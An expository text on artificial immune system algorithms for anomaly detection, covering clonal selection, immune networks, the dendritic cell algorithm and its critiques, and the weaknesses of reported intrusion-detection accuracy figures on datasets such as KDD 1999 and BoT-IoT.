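Anomaly detection has no score like OneMax's, because nobody can say how close a detector is to an attack that has not happened yet. Clonal selection becomes usable when there are examples or feedback, such as when an operator confirms an alarm or, in some defences for language-model agents, when a blocked attack leads the system to update its stored "antibodies".

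Andrew Watkins and colleagues developed the Artificial Immune Recognition System (AIRS), which learns from labelled examples, in the early 2000s. It keeps memory cells, each a point in the data space with a class label. For each training example, the program finds the closest memory cell of the same class and makes mutated copies of it, making more copies the closer the cell is to the example. The copies compete for a limited supply of "resources", and the program deletes those that fit the example badly. The best survivor becomes a memory cell if it is closer to the example than the original, and it replaces the original if the two cells are very close together. To classify a new item, the program takes a vote among the nearest memory cells.

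AIRS's developers reported accuracy close to that of established classifiers on standard datasets such as Iris. AIRS classifies by an ordinary nearest-neighbour vote, and its immune part replaces the training examples with a smaller set of points. Judging that part would require comparing it with other ways of shrinking the same training set. AIRS also needs labelled examples of every class, so it can learn to separate normal connections from known attacks but cannot learn from normal data alone.

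After their test on mail connections failed, Kim and Bentley worked on the problem that what counts as normal can change. Their dynamic clonal selection algorithm, published in 2002, takes detectors through much the same stages as LISYS, from immature to mature to memory, and also relies on an operator to confirm alarms.

The program could learn a gradually changing self in this way, but memory detectors had no age limit, so they kept reporting behaviour that had once been abnormal after it became normal. The next version therefore deleted a memory detector once the operator had rejected one of its alarms. This reduced false positives, but it gave the operator more work and removed detectors that had caught real attacks. Kim and Bentley then used mutated copies of the deleted memory detectors as new immature detectors, reasoning that a pattern that was once useful is a better starting point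 than a random string. The mutated copies still have to pass tolerization, so negative selection still filters them.

### Detectors that act on one another

In all these algorithms, the cells respond to data and affect each other only by competing for places. In 1974 the immunologist Niels Jerne proposed that antibodies also recognise other antibodies. An antibody has a region that binds to targets, and it carries markers that other antibodies can bind to. An antigen may therefore stimulate one type of antibody, which stimulates a second, and so on. Binding to a target stimulates a cell, while being bound by another antibody suppresses it. In this view, the network stays active without infection, and memory is a lasting change in its balance.

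Farmer, Packard and Perelson (1986), in *The Immune System, Adaptation, and Machine Learning*, turned this idea into a model that a computer could simulate. Let *x*ᵢ be the concentration of antibody type *i* and *y*ₖ that of antigen *k*. Let *m*ᵢⱼ be the strength with which type *i* recognises type *j*, and *a*ᵢₖ the strength with which it recognises antigen *k*. In this notation, the concentration of type *i* changes at the rate

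d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *c* [ Σⱼ *m*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ − *k*₁ Σⱼ *m*ⱼᵢ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + Σₖ *a*ᵢₖ*x*ᵢ*y*ₖ ] − *k*₂*x*ᵢ

The first sum is the stimulation that type *i* receives from recognising other antibodies. The second is its suppression when other antibodies recognise it, and *k*₁ sets the strength of suppression relative to stimulation. The third is stimulation by antigens. Each sum multiplies two concentrations because molecules must meet to bind, and *c* reflects how often they meet and how many new antibodies each meeting produces. The last term is natural death at the rate *k*₂.

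Suppose type A recognises type B with strength 0.5, B does not recognise A, and A recognises an antigen with strength 0.4. Let the concentrations be 1 for A, 2 for B and 2 for the antigen, with *c* = *k*₁ = 1 and *k*₂ = 0.3. A gains 1 from recognising B and 0.8 from the antigen and loses 0.3 to death, so it grows at a rate of 1.5. B loses 1 to suppression and 0.6 to death, so it shrinks at a rate of 1.6. If the antigen then disappears, A still grows at a rate of 0.7, because B continues to stimulate it. The network can therefore retain a response without the antigen, although in this small example the effect fades as B dies out.

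The equation describes the concentrations of existing types. A full network model also removes types that nothing stimulates and adds new ones, so the list of variables changes. Farmer and colleagues pointed out the model's similarity to John Holland's classifier system, in which if-then rules compete and gain or lose strength. In *A Rosetta Stone for Connectionism*, Farmer later grouped immune networks with neural networks and classifier systems as mathematically similar models in which a limited set of connections determines how variables affect one another.

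### Removing redundant cells with aiNet

The network algorithm aiNet uses a much simpler form of suppression. De Castro and Von Zuben (2000), in *An Evolutionary Immune Network for Data Clustering*, designed it to summarise unlabelled data with a small number of cells. For each data point, the program selects the closest cells, clones them and moves each clone towards the point:

*C*′ = *C* − α(*C* − *X*)

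Here *C* is the clone's position, *X* is the data point and α is a rate that is smaller for cells closer to the data point. With α = 0.5 and a data point at 0.6, a clone at 0.2 moves to 0.4. Unlike CLONALG's random mutations, these always move the clone toward the data point.

The program keeps the best clones and then applies suppression, which deletes one of any two cells that are closer together than a threshold. It does this first among the clones made for one data point and later across the whole network, because different points may produce nearly identical cells. With a threshold of 0.05, cells at 0.30 and 0.31 are redundant, while one at 0.50 is not. A higher threshold leaves fewer cells and a coarser picture of the data.

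The program finds groups in the data by linking the remaining cells with the shortest possible set of connections and cutting any link that is much longer than its neighbours. In a test with 50 points in five groups, aiNet reduced the data by 66%, to 17 cells. In another, with two interlocking rings, it reduced the data by 92.6%. It found the right number of groups in both tests, but these were easy artificial problems. De Castro and Von Zuben listed several drawbacks: the user has to set many parameters, the results are sensitive to the suppression threshold, the computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, and overlapping groups are hard to separate.

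For anomaly detection, a user could train aiNet on normal data and report any item far from every cell. The cells would then represent self, and the method would be close to the positive selection that Stibor and Timmis tested, except that it would use suppression instead of averaging similar examples. Suppression can also reduce the number of nonself detectors. This saves memory and checking time, but two detectors that lie close together rarely cover exactly the same items, so deleting one may leave some nonself items undetected.

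Immunologists now give Jerne's theory much less weight than they did in the 1970s and 1980s, though it still has defenders. The chapter *Early network findings and ideas* presents suppressor T cells specific to one antigen as compelling evidence for the network, and accuses the theory's critics of denying much published data on suppression. Whether the theory is right matters little for aiNet, because its distance rule for deleting near-duplicates would work equally well if antibodies never recognised one another. It matters more for anyone who expects an artificial network to regulate itself or retain memories because the immune system supposedly does so.

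## Danger signals and the dendritic cell algorithm

The anomaly detectors described so far compare each item with what the system has already seen. But familiarity is a poor guide to harm, because a new employee's first connection is unfamiliar but harmless, while an intruder with a stolen password can look familiar. In *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems*, Aickelin and Cayzer (2002) drew on Polly Matzinger's danger theory and proposed checking whether damage is occurring near the item instead.

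### Danger theory in immunology

Immunologists disagreed about what produces costimulation, the second signal that a lymphocyte needs before it attacks. One source is the antigen-presenting cell, which collects debris in the tissue and displays pieces of it to lymphocytes, but something must first prompt this cell to send the signal. In 1989 Charles Janeway proposed that it responds to molecules that only microbes make. His theory explains why vaccines need added microbial material to work well, but not why the body tolerates its gut bacteria, which make the same molecules.

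In 1994, Matzinger proposed that the signal that triggers an immune response comes from the body's own cells when they die from injury or stress. Cells that undergo normal, programmed death release other molecules, which suppress a response. A harmless foreign substance therefore provokes no immune response, because no cells near it are being damaged.

An injured cell creates a danger zone around itself. Antigen-presenting cells in the zone pick up whatever proteins are there and carry them to a lymph node, where lymphocytes that match them multiply. Some of these proteins will belong to the body, so the theory predicts some attacks on healthy tissue during an infection. In the theory's account, these attacks end after the infection clears, because lymphocytes that match harmless proteins keep meeting them without a danger signal and die. Lymphocytes that match the microbe no longer meet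 it and go back to rest.

Danger theory's standing was uncertain when computer scientists adopted it. Aickelin and Cayzer called it controversial and noted that cuts and transplants cause damage to which the immune system should not respond. Eight years later, in a survey of the field, Greensmith and colleagues wrote that immunologists had been slow to accept the theory, that experimental evidence was lacking and that nobody had found a single "danger signal", although knowledge of the molecules involved was improving. Aickelin and Cayzer said that the theory's truth mattered little to them if it helped to build better systems. That is reasonable, but it means that algorithms based on the theory have to be judged by their own results.

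### Danger signals in a computer

Aickelin and Cayzer suggested measurable signs of danger: memory use that is too low or too high, inappropriate disk activity, files that change unexpectedly often, programs that end abnormally, and the presence of nonself. When such a sign appears, the system would examine the programs or connections "near" it. In the body, nearness is physical and serves as a stand-in for causality. They proposed that in a computer it could mean that two programs started at about the same time, ran at the same time or used the same resources.

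Researchers expected danger signals to remove the need for a complete map of self or nonself, which becomes impractical as networks grow, and to make the system less reliant on people. LISYS needed an operator to supply its second signal, and waiting for that person gave an attack more time to do damage.

Aickelin and Cayzer also answered the charge that "danger" was only a new label for "nonself". They argued that danger is grounded in something that has happened, whereas nonself is usually a set of feature values with no further meaning. This holds for a crashed program but is less convincing for memory use or disk activity, because someone must first decide how much is normal for that machine. Their own list of signals also included nonself. They acknowledged that choosing a suitable signal would be difficult and might matter as much as the choice of scoring function does in an evolutionary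 algorithm.

### The dendritic cell algorithm

Dendritic cells are antigen-presenting cells that respond to damage and to normal cell death. A dendritic cell that meets mostly danger signals becomes "mature" and activates the T cells that bind to the antigen it carries, while one that meets mostly safe signals becomes "semi-mature" and makes T cells tolerate that antigen. Julie Greensmith, Uwe Aickelin and colleagues based the dendritic cell algorithm, first published in 2005, on this behaviour.

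The algorithm receives two streams of data. One consists of items, which are only identifiers. In the main experiments, each item is the ID number of a running program, and the stream repeats that number every time the program makes a system call. The other stream consists of signals, which are measurements of the whole machine, updated once a second. The algorithm looks for identifiers that keep appearing when the signals are bad, without examining what the items contain.

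The designer assigns each signal to one of four categories. A PAMP signal, such as a burst of network error messages, is strong evidence of an anomaly. It is named after Janeway's microbial molecules (pathogen-associated molecular patterns). A danger signal, such as the number of packets sent per second, is weaker evidence, because it can also be high in normal use. A safe signal indicates normal operation. An inflammation signal amplifies the other three.

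A population of artificial cells, usually 100, samples both streams. At every update, each cell picks up some items and adds three weighted sums of the signals to its running totals. Greensmith and colleagues used these weights to detect port scans:

| Running total | PAMP | Danger | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costimulation | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Semi-mature | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mature | 8 | 4 | −12 |

When the costimulation total passes the cell's migration threshold, the cell stops sampling and labels everything it carries. The label is "anomalous" if the mature total is larger than the semi-mature total, and "normal" otherwise. The cell then empties itself and starts again. In terms of the summed signals, the label is "anomalous" when

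8*P* + 4*D* > 13*S*

where *P*, *D* and *S* are the PAMP, danger and safe signals that the cell has accumulated. One unit of safe signal therefore cancels more than three units of danger signal. Inflammation doubles all the sums, so it makes cells migrate sooner but does not change the label that a given set of signals produces.

Each cell has its own random threshold, so some cells sample a second or two of activity and others a longer stretch. Strong signals of any kind shorten the stretch. An item's score is the fraction of times that cells presented it as anomalous, out of all the times they presented it. Many cells sample the same program, so one cell's mistake has little effect on the score.

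### The deterministic version

The original program had more than 15 adjustable parameters and many random steps. *Artificial Dendritic Cells* (2009), an account from the developers' side, admitted that it was unclear which components did what, or even what was detecting the anomalies. Greensmith and Aickelin (2010), in *The Deterministic Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, removed the randomness. Their version deals items out to the cells in turn, spaces the cells' lifespans evenly and uses only danger and safe signals. At each update it calculates

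csm = *S* + *D*

*k* = *D* − 2*S*

Every cell subtracts csm from its remaining lifespan and adds *k* to its total. When the lifespan runs out, the cell labels its items anomalous if the total is positive.

Suppose that each second a program makes three system calls, and three cells with lifespans of 30, 60 and 90 receive one call each. In the first second the danger signal is 10 and the safe signal is 20, so csm is 30 and *k* is −30. In the next second the danger signal is 45 and the safe signal is 5, so csm is 50 and *k* is 35. In the third they are 50 and 0, so both csm and *k* are 50.

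| Lifespan | Seconds sampled | Total *k* | Copies of the item | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | −30 | 1 | Normal |
| 60 | 2 | 5 | 2 | Anomalous |
| 90 | 3 | 55 | 3 | Anomalous |

In their first lifespans, the cells present the program six times, five of them as anomalous, so its score is 5/6, or about 0.83. The one normal presentation comes from the first cell, which migrated before the trouble began.

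This score treats the second cell's total of 5 the same as the third cell's 55. Greensmith and Aickelin therefore introduced another score, which divides the sum of the cells' *k* totals by the number of copies presented. Here it is 30/6, or 5. As printed, the formula counts each cell's total once, however many copies the cell carried, so a program with the same history but ten times as many calls would score only 0.5. Greensmith and Aickelin compared the score with a threshold based on the average *k* total per cell, which suggests that they meant to average over copies. That average would be 24 here.

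The test of the new version used an earlier recording of a port scan, which contained about 25,000 items and 38 pairs of signals. The scanning program nmap and its parent process counted as anomalous, while a command shell and the remote-login program counted as normal.

| Process | Original score | Deterministic score |
|---|---|---|
| nmap | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Parent process | 0.901 | 0.830 |
| Command shell | 0.711 | 0.623 |
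| Remote login | 0.070 | 0.202 |

Both versions rank the processes in the same order. With a threshold of 0.69, the deterministic version classifies all four processes correctly, while the original would report the shell. But the threshold is hard to justify because it is the average danger signal divided by the average safe signal in the same recording. In a session where the danger signal averaged higher than the safe signal, the threshold would exceed 1 and the program could never report anything.

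Greensmith and Aickelin also shifted the signals in time relative to the items. The algorithm still gave correct results when the signals arrived up to almost ten seconds late, and worked best with a delay of two to four seconds. When the signals came early, it misclassified both normal and anomalous processes, because a cell has no record of signals from before its current lifespan. The algorithm is well suited to detecting danger that follows its cause within a few seconds. It would probably miss a program that did its damage slowly and became inactive before the signals rose.

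### The comparison with a self-organising map

The developers' most detailed comparison with an established method used a self-organising map, a neural network that arranges typical combinations of measurements on a grid. Greensmith and colleagues tested both methods on SYN scans, which send the opening packet of a connection to many machines but never complete the connection, so the attempts do not appear in system logs. The monitored machine ran the scan itself, as when someone inside an organisation looks for weak points. The scan covered 254 addresses, and about 70 of the machines at those addresses were available at any one time.

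They recorded two sessions of 7,000 seconds each, with 13 million items in all. In one, the items came almost entirely from the scan and its parent process. In the other, someone also used the Firefox browser through the monitored connection, for downloads, chat and e-mail. There were seven signals:

| Category | Measurements |
|---|---|
| PAMP | "Destination unreachable" errors per second; connection resets per second |
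| Danger | Packets sent per second; share of packets that use TCP |
| Safe | Steadiness of the sending rate; average packet size |
| Inflammation | Whether an administrator has logged in remotely |

The researchers trained the map on ten sessions of normal use, each about an hour long. The map measured the distance from each new set of signals to the nearest point on its grid, and classified the set as anomalous if this exceeded 65, the median they had observed. To score a program, they paired each of its system calls with the signals from about the same second and took the average. They ran each method ten times.

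Both methods gave the scan high scores when it began. Both also gave Firefox high scores while the scan was running, although the dendritic cell algorithm had scored it low beforehand. The researchers report scores rather than rates of true and false positives, and the scores depend heavily on how many items go into each calculation. When the dendritic cell algorithm scored items in batches of 10,000, only the scan rose above the threshold of 0.5, and only briefly. In batches of 100,000, nothing did. These are the scores for the first of the largest batches that the two methods had in common:

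| | Dendritic cell algorithm | Self-organising map |
|---|---|---|
| Scan, browser not monitored | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Scan, browser monitored | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Browser | 0.05 | 0.03 |

For the significance tests, the researchers used smaller batches and compared the scores with rank-based Mann-Whitney tests. The two methods differed on the scan (*p* = 0.002), and a further test favoured the dendritic cell algorithm (*p* = 0.0001). For Firefox, *p* was 0.02, which was above the 1% significance level the researchers had chosen because they had more than 300 data points. They therefore concluded that the methods performed equally well on normal programs. At the 5% level, which they used elsewhere in the paper, the difference for Firefox would also have been significant.

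These tests are weaker evidence than their *p*-values imply. They compare scores that the two methods calculate differently, so a higher score for the scan does not necessarily mean better detection. Lowering the map's distance threshold would have raised its scores for both the scan and the browser. In the session without the monitored browser, the map's score for the scan was more than twice as high in the largest batches. The hundreds of data points also came from two sessions on one machine, so they cannot be treated as independent tests.

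As a baseline, the researchers applied *k*-means clustering, a standard way of dividing data into groups, to the signals alone. This produced two groups containing 52% and 48% of the data, which the researchers took as evidence that the signals alone could not separate normal from anomalous activity. Applying a simple threshold to the same weighted sum of signals, without the cells, would have been a more informative baseline.

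### How much the designer has to know

Although the developers presented the lack of a training phase as an advantage, they had chosen the seven signals after monitoring many system variables during scans and normal use, and had scaled them to fit what they saw. For example, they knew that packets average 70 to 90 bytes in normal traffic and shrink to about 40 bytes during a SYN scan, and set the safe signal for packet size accordingly. The self-organising map received the same measurements, but no information about which of them indicated a scan. Greensmith and colleagues suggested that the heavy weights on the PAMP and danger signals might explain their algorithm's better result on the scan.

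A detector can legitimately use expert knowledge, but this limits what we can conclude from the results about unknown attacks. A PAMP signal is defined as a "signature of abnormal behaviour", which makes this part of the algorithm close to signature detection. An attack that affects none of the chosen measurements would go undetected, however unusual it was. A careful attacker might also be able to produce safe signals. One of them is high whenever the machine sends packets at a steady rate, so scanning at a constant speed would help to make the scan look normal. In the session without the monitored browser, this signal performed poorly, falling in response to the scan in only a few places.

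Without expert knowledge, the assignment of signals could be quite arbitrary. *Introducing Dendritic Cells as a Novel Immune-Inspired Algorithm for Anomoly Detection* (2010), which describes the first prototype, used a standard set of 700 breast-cancer records with nine attributes each. The attributes with the largest standard deviations, such as cell size and cell shape, became the danger signals, although high variation does not in itself indicate damage. Greensmith, Aickelin and Twycross (2009), in *Articulation and Clarification of the Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, tested different assignments on a port scan and found that the choice of signals influenced the algorithm's behaviour.

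In their survey, Greensmith and colleagues conceded that someone still has to classify the signals in advance and choose a suitable identifier for the items. They argued that the signals need only be rough indications of what is normal or anomalous, not absolute definitions. Rough indications are easier to supply than a complete record of self, provided the designer knows roughly what an attack will do to the machine.

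### Blame by association

Firefox scored high because it was active at the same time as the scan. Timing is the algorithm's only evidence about causes, and the biological theory has the same weakness. Greensmith and colleagues noted in the survey that a dendritic cell may collect the body's own proteins along with a microbe's, and that researchers have used this to explain why symptoms of multiple sclerosis often accompany an infection.

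The developers relied on repeated sampling to correct such errors. This works if the harmless program also runs when nothing is wrong, because the samples from those periods offset the ones taken during an attack. Larger batches widened the relative gap between the scan and the browser, but they also lowered the scan's score. Repeated sampling does not help with a harmless program that runs only during the attack, such as a backup that an administrator starts in response. All the cells receive the same signals at the same time, so they tend to make the same mistake.

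### A linear classifier with a filter

Stibor, Oates and colleagues (2009) made a more fundamental criticism in *Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, showing that the weighted sums amount to a collection of linear classifiers, which separate normal from anomalous with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. In the deterministic version, a cell's label depends only on which side of the line *D* = 2*S* its accumulated signals fall. The designer fixes this line in advance, so the algorithm cannot adjust it to the data.

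The cells all use the same weights, so their lines are parallel. Adding more cells therefore does not help, whereas lines at different angles could together enclose a complicated region. Stibor and colleagues concluded that the algorithm's applicability to more complex problems was "highly limited". A straight-line rule cannot even detect Aickelin and Cayzer's first example of a danger signal, memory use that is either too low or too high, from the raw measurement. The designer would first have to convert the measurement into a distance from normal memory use.

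Robert Oates, a co-author of the critique, had been adapting the algorithm for security robots at Nottingham, where Greensmith and Aickelin also worked. In *The Suitability of the Dendritic Cell Algorithm for Robotic Security Applications* (2010), he accepted that traditional machine learning would probably outperform the existing algorithm. He still recommended modifying it rather than abandoning it, because he had found that it filters out sensor noise. Each cell adds up signals over a period before producing an output, so brief fluctuations tend to cancel out. He proposed keeping this filter and adding a training phase and a nonlinear classifier.

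*Quiet in Class* (Gu, Feyereisl, Greensmith, Aickelin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the filter was worth keeping. The team generated 100 artificial datasets, each with two measurements and two classes, normal and anomalous. The classes ranged from completely overlapping in some datasets to easily separable in others, and each class lasted for a long stretch before the other took over. They compared the dendritic cell algorithm with three forms of a linear support vector machine trained on labelled examples of both classes: by itself, with its output averaged over windows of fixed length, and with its output averaged over windows that end, like a cell's lifespan, when the accumulated signal reaches a limit.

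The support vector machine with fixed windows did best, followed by the support vector machine with variable windows, the dendritic cell algorithm, and the support vector machine alone. The paper only plots the error rates, but all the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. Filtering helps because a weak classifier becomes much more accurate when it combines many readings from the same state. If each reading is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 readings is right about 85% of the time. But the dendritic cell algorithm's method of setting the window length worked less well than choosing a good fixed length.

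The test could not show how much a nonlinear classifier would add, because the data suited a linear rule. The data also contained long stretches of each class, which suited any kind of averaging. The dendritic cell algorithm was not quite as untrained as it seems, since the researchers used the correct labels to decide which measurement was the danger signal and which was the safe one.

Gu and colleagues concluded that, if ordinary components do each job better, the developers face a danger that "'fixing' the DCA will eradicate it entirely". *Theoretical formulation and analysis of the deterministic dendritic cell algorithm* (2013) supplied the formal definition of the algorithm that critics had found missing, along with an analysis of its running time.

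Gu and colleagues did not test the use of different time windows across the population or the sampling of items. Sampling lets the algorithm identify a suspect program, whereas a filtered classifier only detects when something is wrong. But identifying the program does not require artificial cells. In tests of the self-organising map, researchers scored each program by using timestamps to match system calls to signals.

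## Performance on network traffic and machine faults

Later systems often combine several immune mechanisms, and some developers report very high scores. *Bio-Inspired Adaptive Anomaly Detection in IoT Using Artificial Immune Systems* (Mahmood and Ibrahim, 2025) describes a detector for the Internet of Things (networked devices such as thermostats and industrial sensors) that uses negative selection, danger signals, clonal selection and memory. The paper reports 97.5% accuracy, which is the share of test records the detector correctly labelled as normal or anomalous. The value of such a figure depends on the test data, how the researchers divided them and how well a simpler program would have done.

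### A detector with 97.5% accuracy

The program first compares each record with a memory of up to 500 detectors and raises an alarm if one matches. If none matches, it calculates a danger score from a context signal, such as a jump in processor load, and how far the record deviates from normal behaviour. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm, then copies and mutates the detectors that fit the record best. It adds the copies that perform well to the memory.

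The paper leaves several details unclear. According to the text, the detectors from negative selection also evaluate new records, but in the pseudocode they only supply material for cloning. The formula for the danger score contains an unexplained constant, 88.076, and the paper does not give the threshold. It also does not name the fields used as context signals, and one of the three datasets, BoT-IoT, describes network traffic and has no field for processor load. Mahmood and Ibrahim did not test the system with any mechanism switched off, so their results cannot show which mechanisms helped.

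The other two datasets were UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT. The researchers used 70% of the data for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. The split was stratified, so each part had the same proportions of normal and anomalous records. They did not reserve any type of attack for the test, so the detector could learn from examples of the same types it was tested on. They could have tested how it handles new attacks by leaving every example of one type, such as keylogging, out of the training data and measuring how many the detector caught. The paper claims faster detection and better adaptation to "zero-day" attacks, which exploit weaknesses that defenders do not yet know about, but it gives no measurements of either.

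The comparison with other methods is also weak. Mahmood and Ibrahim list five systems from 2023 to 2025 with accuracies between 90.5% and 95.1%, but their reference list includes none of the five works. They also do not say whether anyone ran those systems on the same data. If the tests differed, a lead of 2.4 percentage points is very little evidence that their system is more accurate. They did not try a simple method, such as a nearest-neighbour test, for comparison.

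### The missing false positive rate

Mahmood and Ibrahim name the false positive rate as one of their measures but never report it. Their other figures imply it, however. They define precision as the share of reported anomalies that are genuine, and recall as the share of genuine anomalies that the detector reports. For BoT-IoT they give an accuracy of 97.9%, a precision of 97.2% and a recall of 98.4%. Let *a* be the fraction of test records that are attacks. The detector then misses 0.016*a* of the records, and its false alarms come to

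0.984*a* × 0.028/0.972 ≈ 0.028*a*

These two kinds of error make up 2.1% of the records, so *a* is about 0.47. The false alarms are then about 1.3% of all records, or 2.5% of the normal ones. The same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 3% for each of the other two datasets. Separate results for 10,000 records from an unnamed dataset imply a rate of 2.4%. On a network with 25,000 normal connections a day, like the one in the main LISYS test, that rate would mean 600 false alarms daily.

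The value of *a* is odd, because BoT-IoT consists almost entirely of attacks. *Towards the Development of Realistic Botnet Dataset in the Internet of Things* (2018), which introduced the data, lists 73,360,900 attack records and only 9,543 normal ones. A program that labelled every record an attack would be 99.987% accurate, so 97.9% would be a poor result. With so few normal records, even a detector that mislabelled all of them as attacks would have a precision of about 99.99% at the reported recall. Mahmood and Ibrahim must therefore have rebalanced the data, but they do not mention doing so.

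Rebalancing such data is sensible, but it leaves few normal records for testing. The dataset's developers recommend a 5% subset, which contains 477 normal records according to *Detecting Botnet Attacks in IoT Environments* (2020). A 15% test share would contain about 72 of them, so a false positive rate of 2.5% would mean about two false alarms. The same share of the full collection would contain about 1,400 normal records. The researchers do not say which version they used.

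### The KDD 1999 data

Much of the earlier research, including the comparison of V-detector with one-class support vector machines, used the KDD Cup 1999 data. These records come from artificial traffic that researchers generated in 1998 to resemble traffic at US Air Force bases. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) noted that nobody had checked whether the artificial traffic would cause false alarms as real traffic does. False positive rates measured on these data may therefore not carry over to a working network.

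They also found that 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates, most of them attacks. Removing the duplicates reduces the attacks in the test set from 250,436 to 29,378, but the normal records only from 60,591 to 47,911. A program that labels every record an attack would be 80.5% accurate on the original test set and 38% accurate on the reduced one. Two denial-of-service floods, called smurf and neptune, make up more than 71% of the original test set. They produce so much traffic that noticing them does not require anomaly detection.

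To measure how difficult the records were, the researchers trained seven standard classifiers on three samples of 50,000 records each. All 21 trained classifiers correctly labelled the same 98% of the training set and the same 87% of the test set. Comparisons between methods therefore depend mostly on the remaining 13% of the test set. Tavallaee and colleagues published a corrected version, NSL-KDD, which has no duplicates and a larger share of difficult records but still consists of the same artificial traffic.

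The KDD test is stricter in one respect than the one Mahmood and Ibrahim used, because its test set includes 14 types of attack that do not occur in the training set. Many researchers lost this advantage by drawing both their training and test records from the training set. Engen, Vincent and Phalp, in *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set*, noted that published results on the data disagree. Different ways of drawing samples are probably one reason.

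### How accuracy hides missed attacks

Powers and He (2008), in *A Hybrid Artificial Immune System and Self Organising Map*, tested negative selection on a 10% version of the KDD data. Their detectors are rules with conditions on up to 18 fields, such as the protocol or the number of connections to the same machine in the past two seconds. A rule may leave fields open, which lets it match more connections. A genetic algorithm produces the candidate rules. Because the training data contained only normal connections, every attack in the test was new to the detectors. These are the results at the setting that caught the most floods:

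| Type of connection | Number in the test | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19,100 | 99.5% |
| Denial of service | 73,100 | 98.9% |
| Probe: a search for weaknesses | 2,300 | 65.4% |
| Remote-to-local: an outsider gains access | 1,000 | 11.6% |
| User-to-root: a user gains an administrator's powers | 19 | 60.3% |

The overall accuracy is about 97.3%, almost the same as Mahmood and Ibrahim's figure, although the detector missed 88% of the remote-to-local attacks. Missing all of them would have lowered the accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points. The plain average of the four attack rates, which gives each class equal weight, is 59%. This weakness is visible because Powers and He published results for each type of attack, which Mahmood and Ibrahim did not.

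The false positive rate was at most 0.6% at all nine settings that Powers and He tried. They compared the settings on the test set itself, so the best figures are somewhat optimistic. Tavallaee and colleagues explain that remote-to-local attacks are hard to detect because they usually use a single connection and are hidden in its contents, whereas floods and most probes involve many connections in a short time. This weakness is not unique to immune systems, since the winner of the original KDD competition detected and correctly classified only 8.4% of these attacks.

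### Learning how the attacks were recorded

A detector can also score well by learning accidental features of the recordings. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, studied this problem with ordinary classifiers on 3.6 million traffic records. In six of the seven attack categories, a single machine sent 99.5% of the attack traffic, and the dataset's developers recorded each category on separate dates. A classifier can therefore recognise many of the attacks from one address or a few dates, which would not help on another network.

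A method based on decision trees scored 92.6% when Roy and Minu used only fields that describe the traffic's behaviour, and 99.3% when they added the time of each record. The score combines precision and recall and weights normal and attack records equally. Recall of attacks was up to 14% higher when they assigned records at random, which puts parts of the same recording session in both the training and the test sets, than when they kept each session whole. With whole sessions and behaviour fields only, the nonlinear classifiers caught more than 99.8% of floods and network scans but none of the DNS beaconing, in which an infected device covertly contacts its controller.

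BoT-IoT has similar weaknesses. Its developers simulated five household devices, ran different types of attack at different times and assigned labels by machine address. Mahmood and Ibrahim selected their fields with measures such as mutual information, which here is how much a field reveals about the label. This method would favour addresses and times unless someone had removed them first, and their paper does not list the fields they chose. *Investigation and rectification of NIDS datasets and standardized feature set derivation* (2022) reports that some traffic leaving the test network in TON_IoT carries an attack label, although it should not be part of the analysis at all.

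A stricter test would be to train a detector on one network and try it on another. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) describes evaluation on a single dataset as the dominant practice and warns that performance drops sharply outside the benchmark. Mahmood and Ibrahim used three datasets, but they report a separate score for each and no test of transfer between them.

### Why faults can be easier to detect

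Powers and He attributed anomaly detectors' false alarms to people sometimes doing new things. Machines are usually more predictable because physical laws limit how their measurements can change. The temperature of a large motor cannot rise by 50 degrees in a second, so a reading that shows this suggests a broken sensor. Measurements may also constrain one another. If a pump's speed and the valve settings stay the same while the flow falls by half, something is wrong, even if each reading would be normal by itself.

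A fault also does not adapt to the detector, whereas an intruder who learns of an activation threshold can stay below it. In addition, engineers can disconnect a sensor or jam a valve on purpose and measure the response.

The main difficulty is that a healthy machine may do something that did not occur during training. An engine that starts in extreme cold or an aircraft that makes an emergency manoeuvre can produce readings as unusual as those of a fault. The problem is less serious when the designer can describe normal operation more completely.

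A simple digital circuit is the easiest case, because the designer knows all its permitted behaviour in advance. Daryl Bradley and Andy Tyrrell applied negative selection to hardware that tests itself. A four-bit counter that counts from 0 to 9 and starts again has 256 possible pairs of present and next states, of which ten are self. After 0011, which is 3, the next state must be 0100. If the last bit is stuck at 1, the circuit moves to 0101 instead, and this pair is nonself. No rare normal states can cause false alarms, provided the list of permitted pairs includes operations such as a reset. But storing the ten permitted pairs would take less memory than covering the other 246 with detectors, unless the detectors are very general.

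### An electrical system at NASA

*Artificial Immune Systems for Diagnostic Classification Problems* describes a program that Mange, Daniszewski and Dunn entered in a 2011 competition to diagnose faults in an electrical system from sensor data collected at NASA's Ames Research Center. The organisers supplied recordings of normal operation and of known failures. Mange and colleagues built their detectors only from the normal recordings, because failure data are unavailable in many applications.

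They treated each sensor separately and described each reading with two numbers. The first was the squared difference between the reading and the sensor's average over the first 20 seconds. The second was how many times in a row the sensor had given exactly the same value. For one sensor whose normal readings varied widely but took only a few values, they used the reading itself instead of the squared difference. Self was the set of points these pairs formed during normal operation, and the detectors were rectangles that contained none of those points.

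The second number can reveal a sensor that has frozen at a plausible value. Suppose a voltmeter normally fluctuates around 24 volts and rarely shows the same value more than three times in a row. If it sticks at exactly 24, the squared difference is zero, which looks perfect, but after 50 identical readings the point (0, 50) lies far outside self.

After the immune part of the program first detected an unusual reading, the program waited for other affected sensors to react. It then used simple statistics to classify each fault as abrupt, intermittent or a gradual drift. Finally, it applied about 25 rules, hand-written from engineering knowledge, working outwards from the power source to combine the results into a diagnosis of the whole system and locate the fault.

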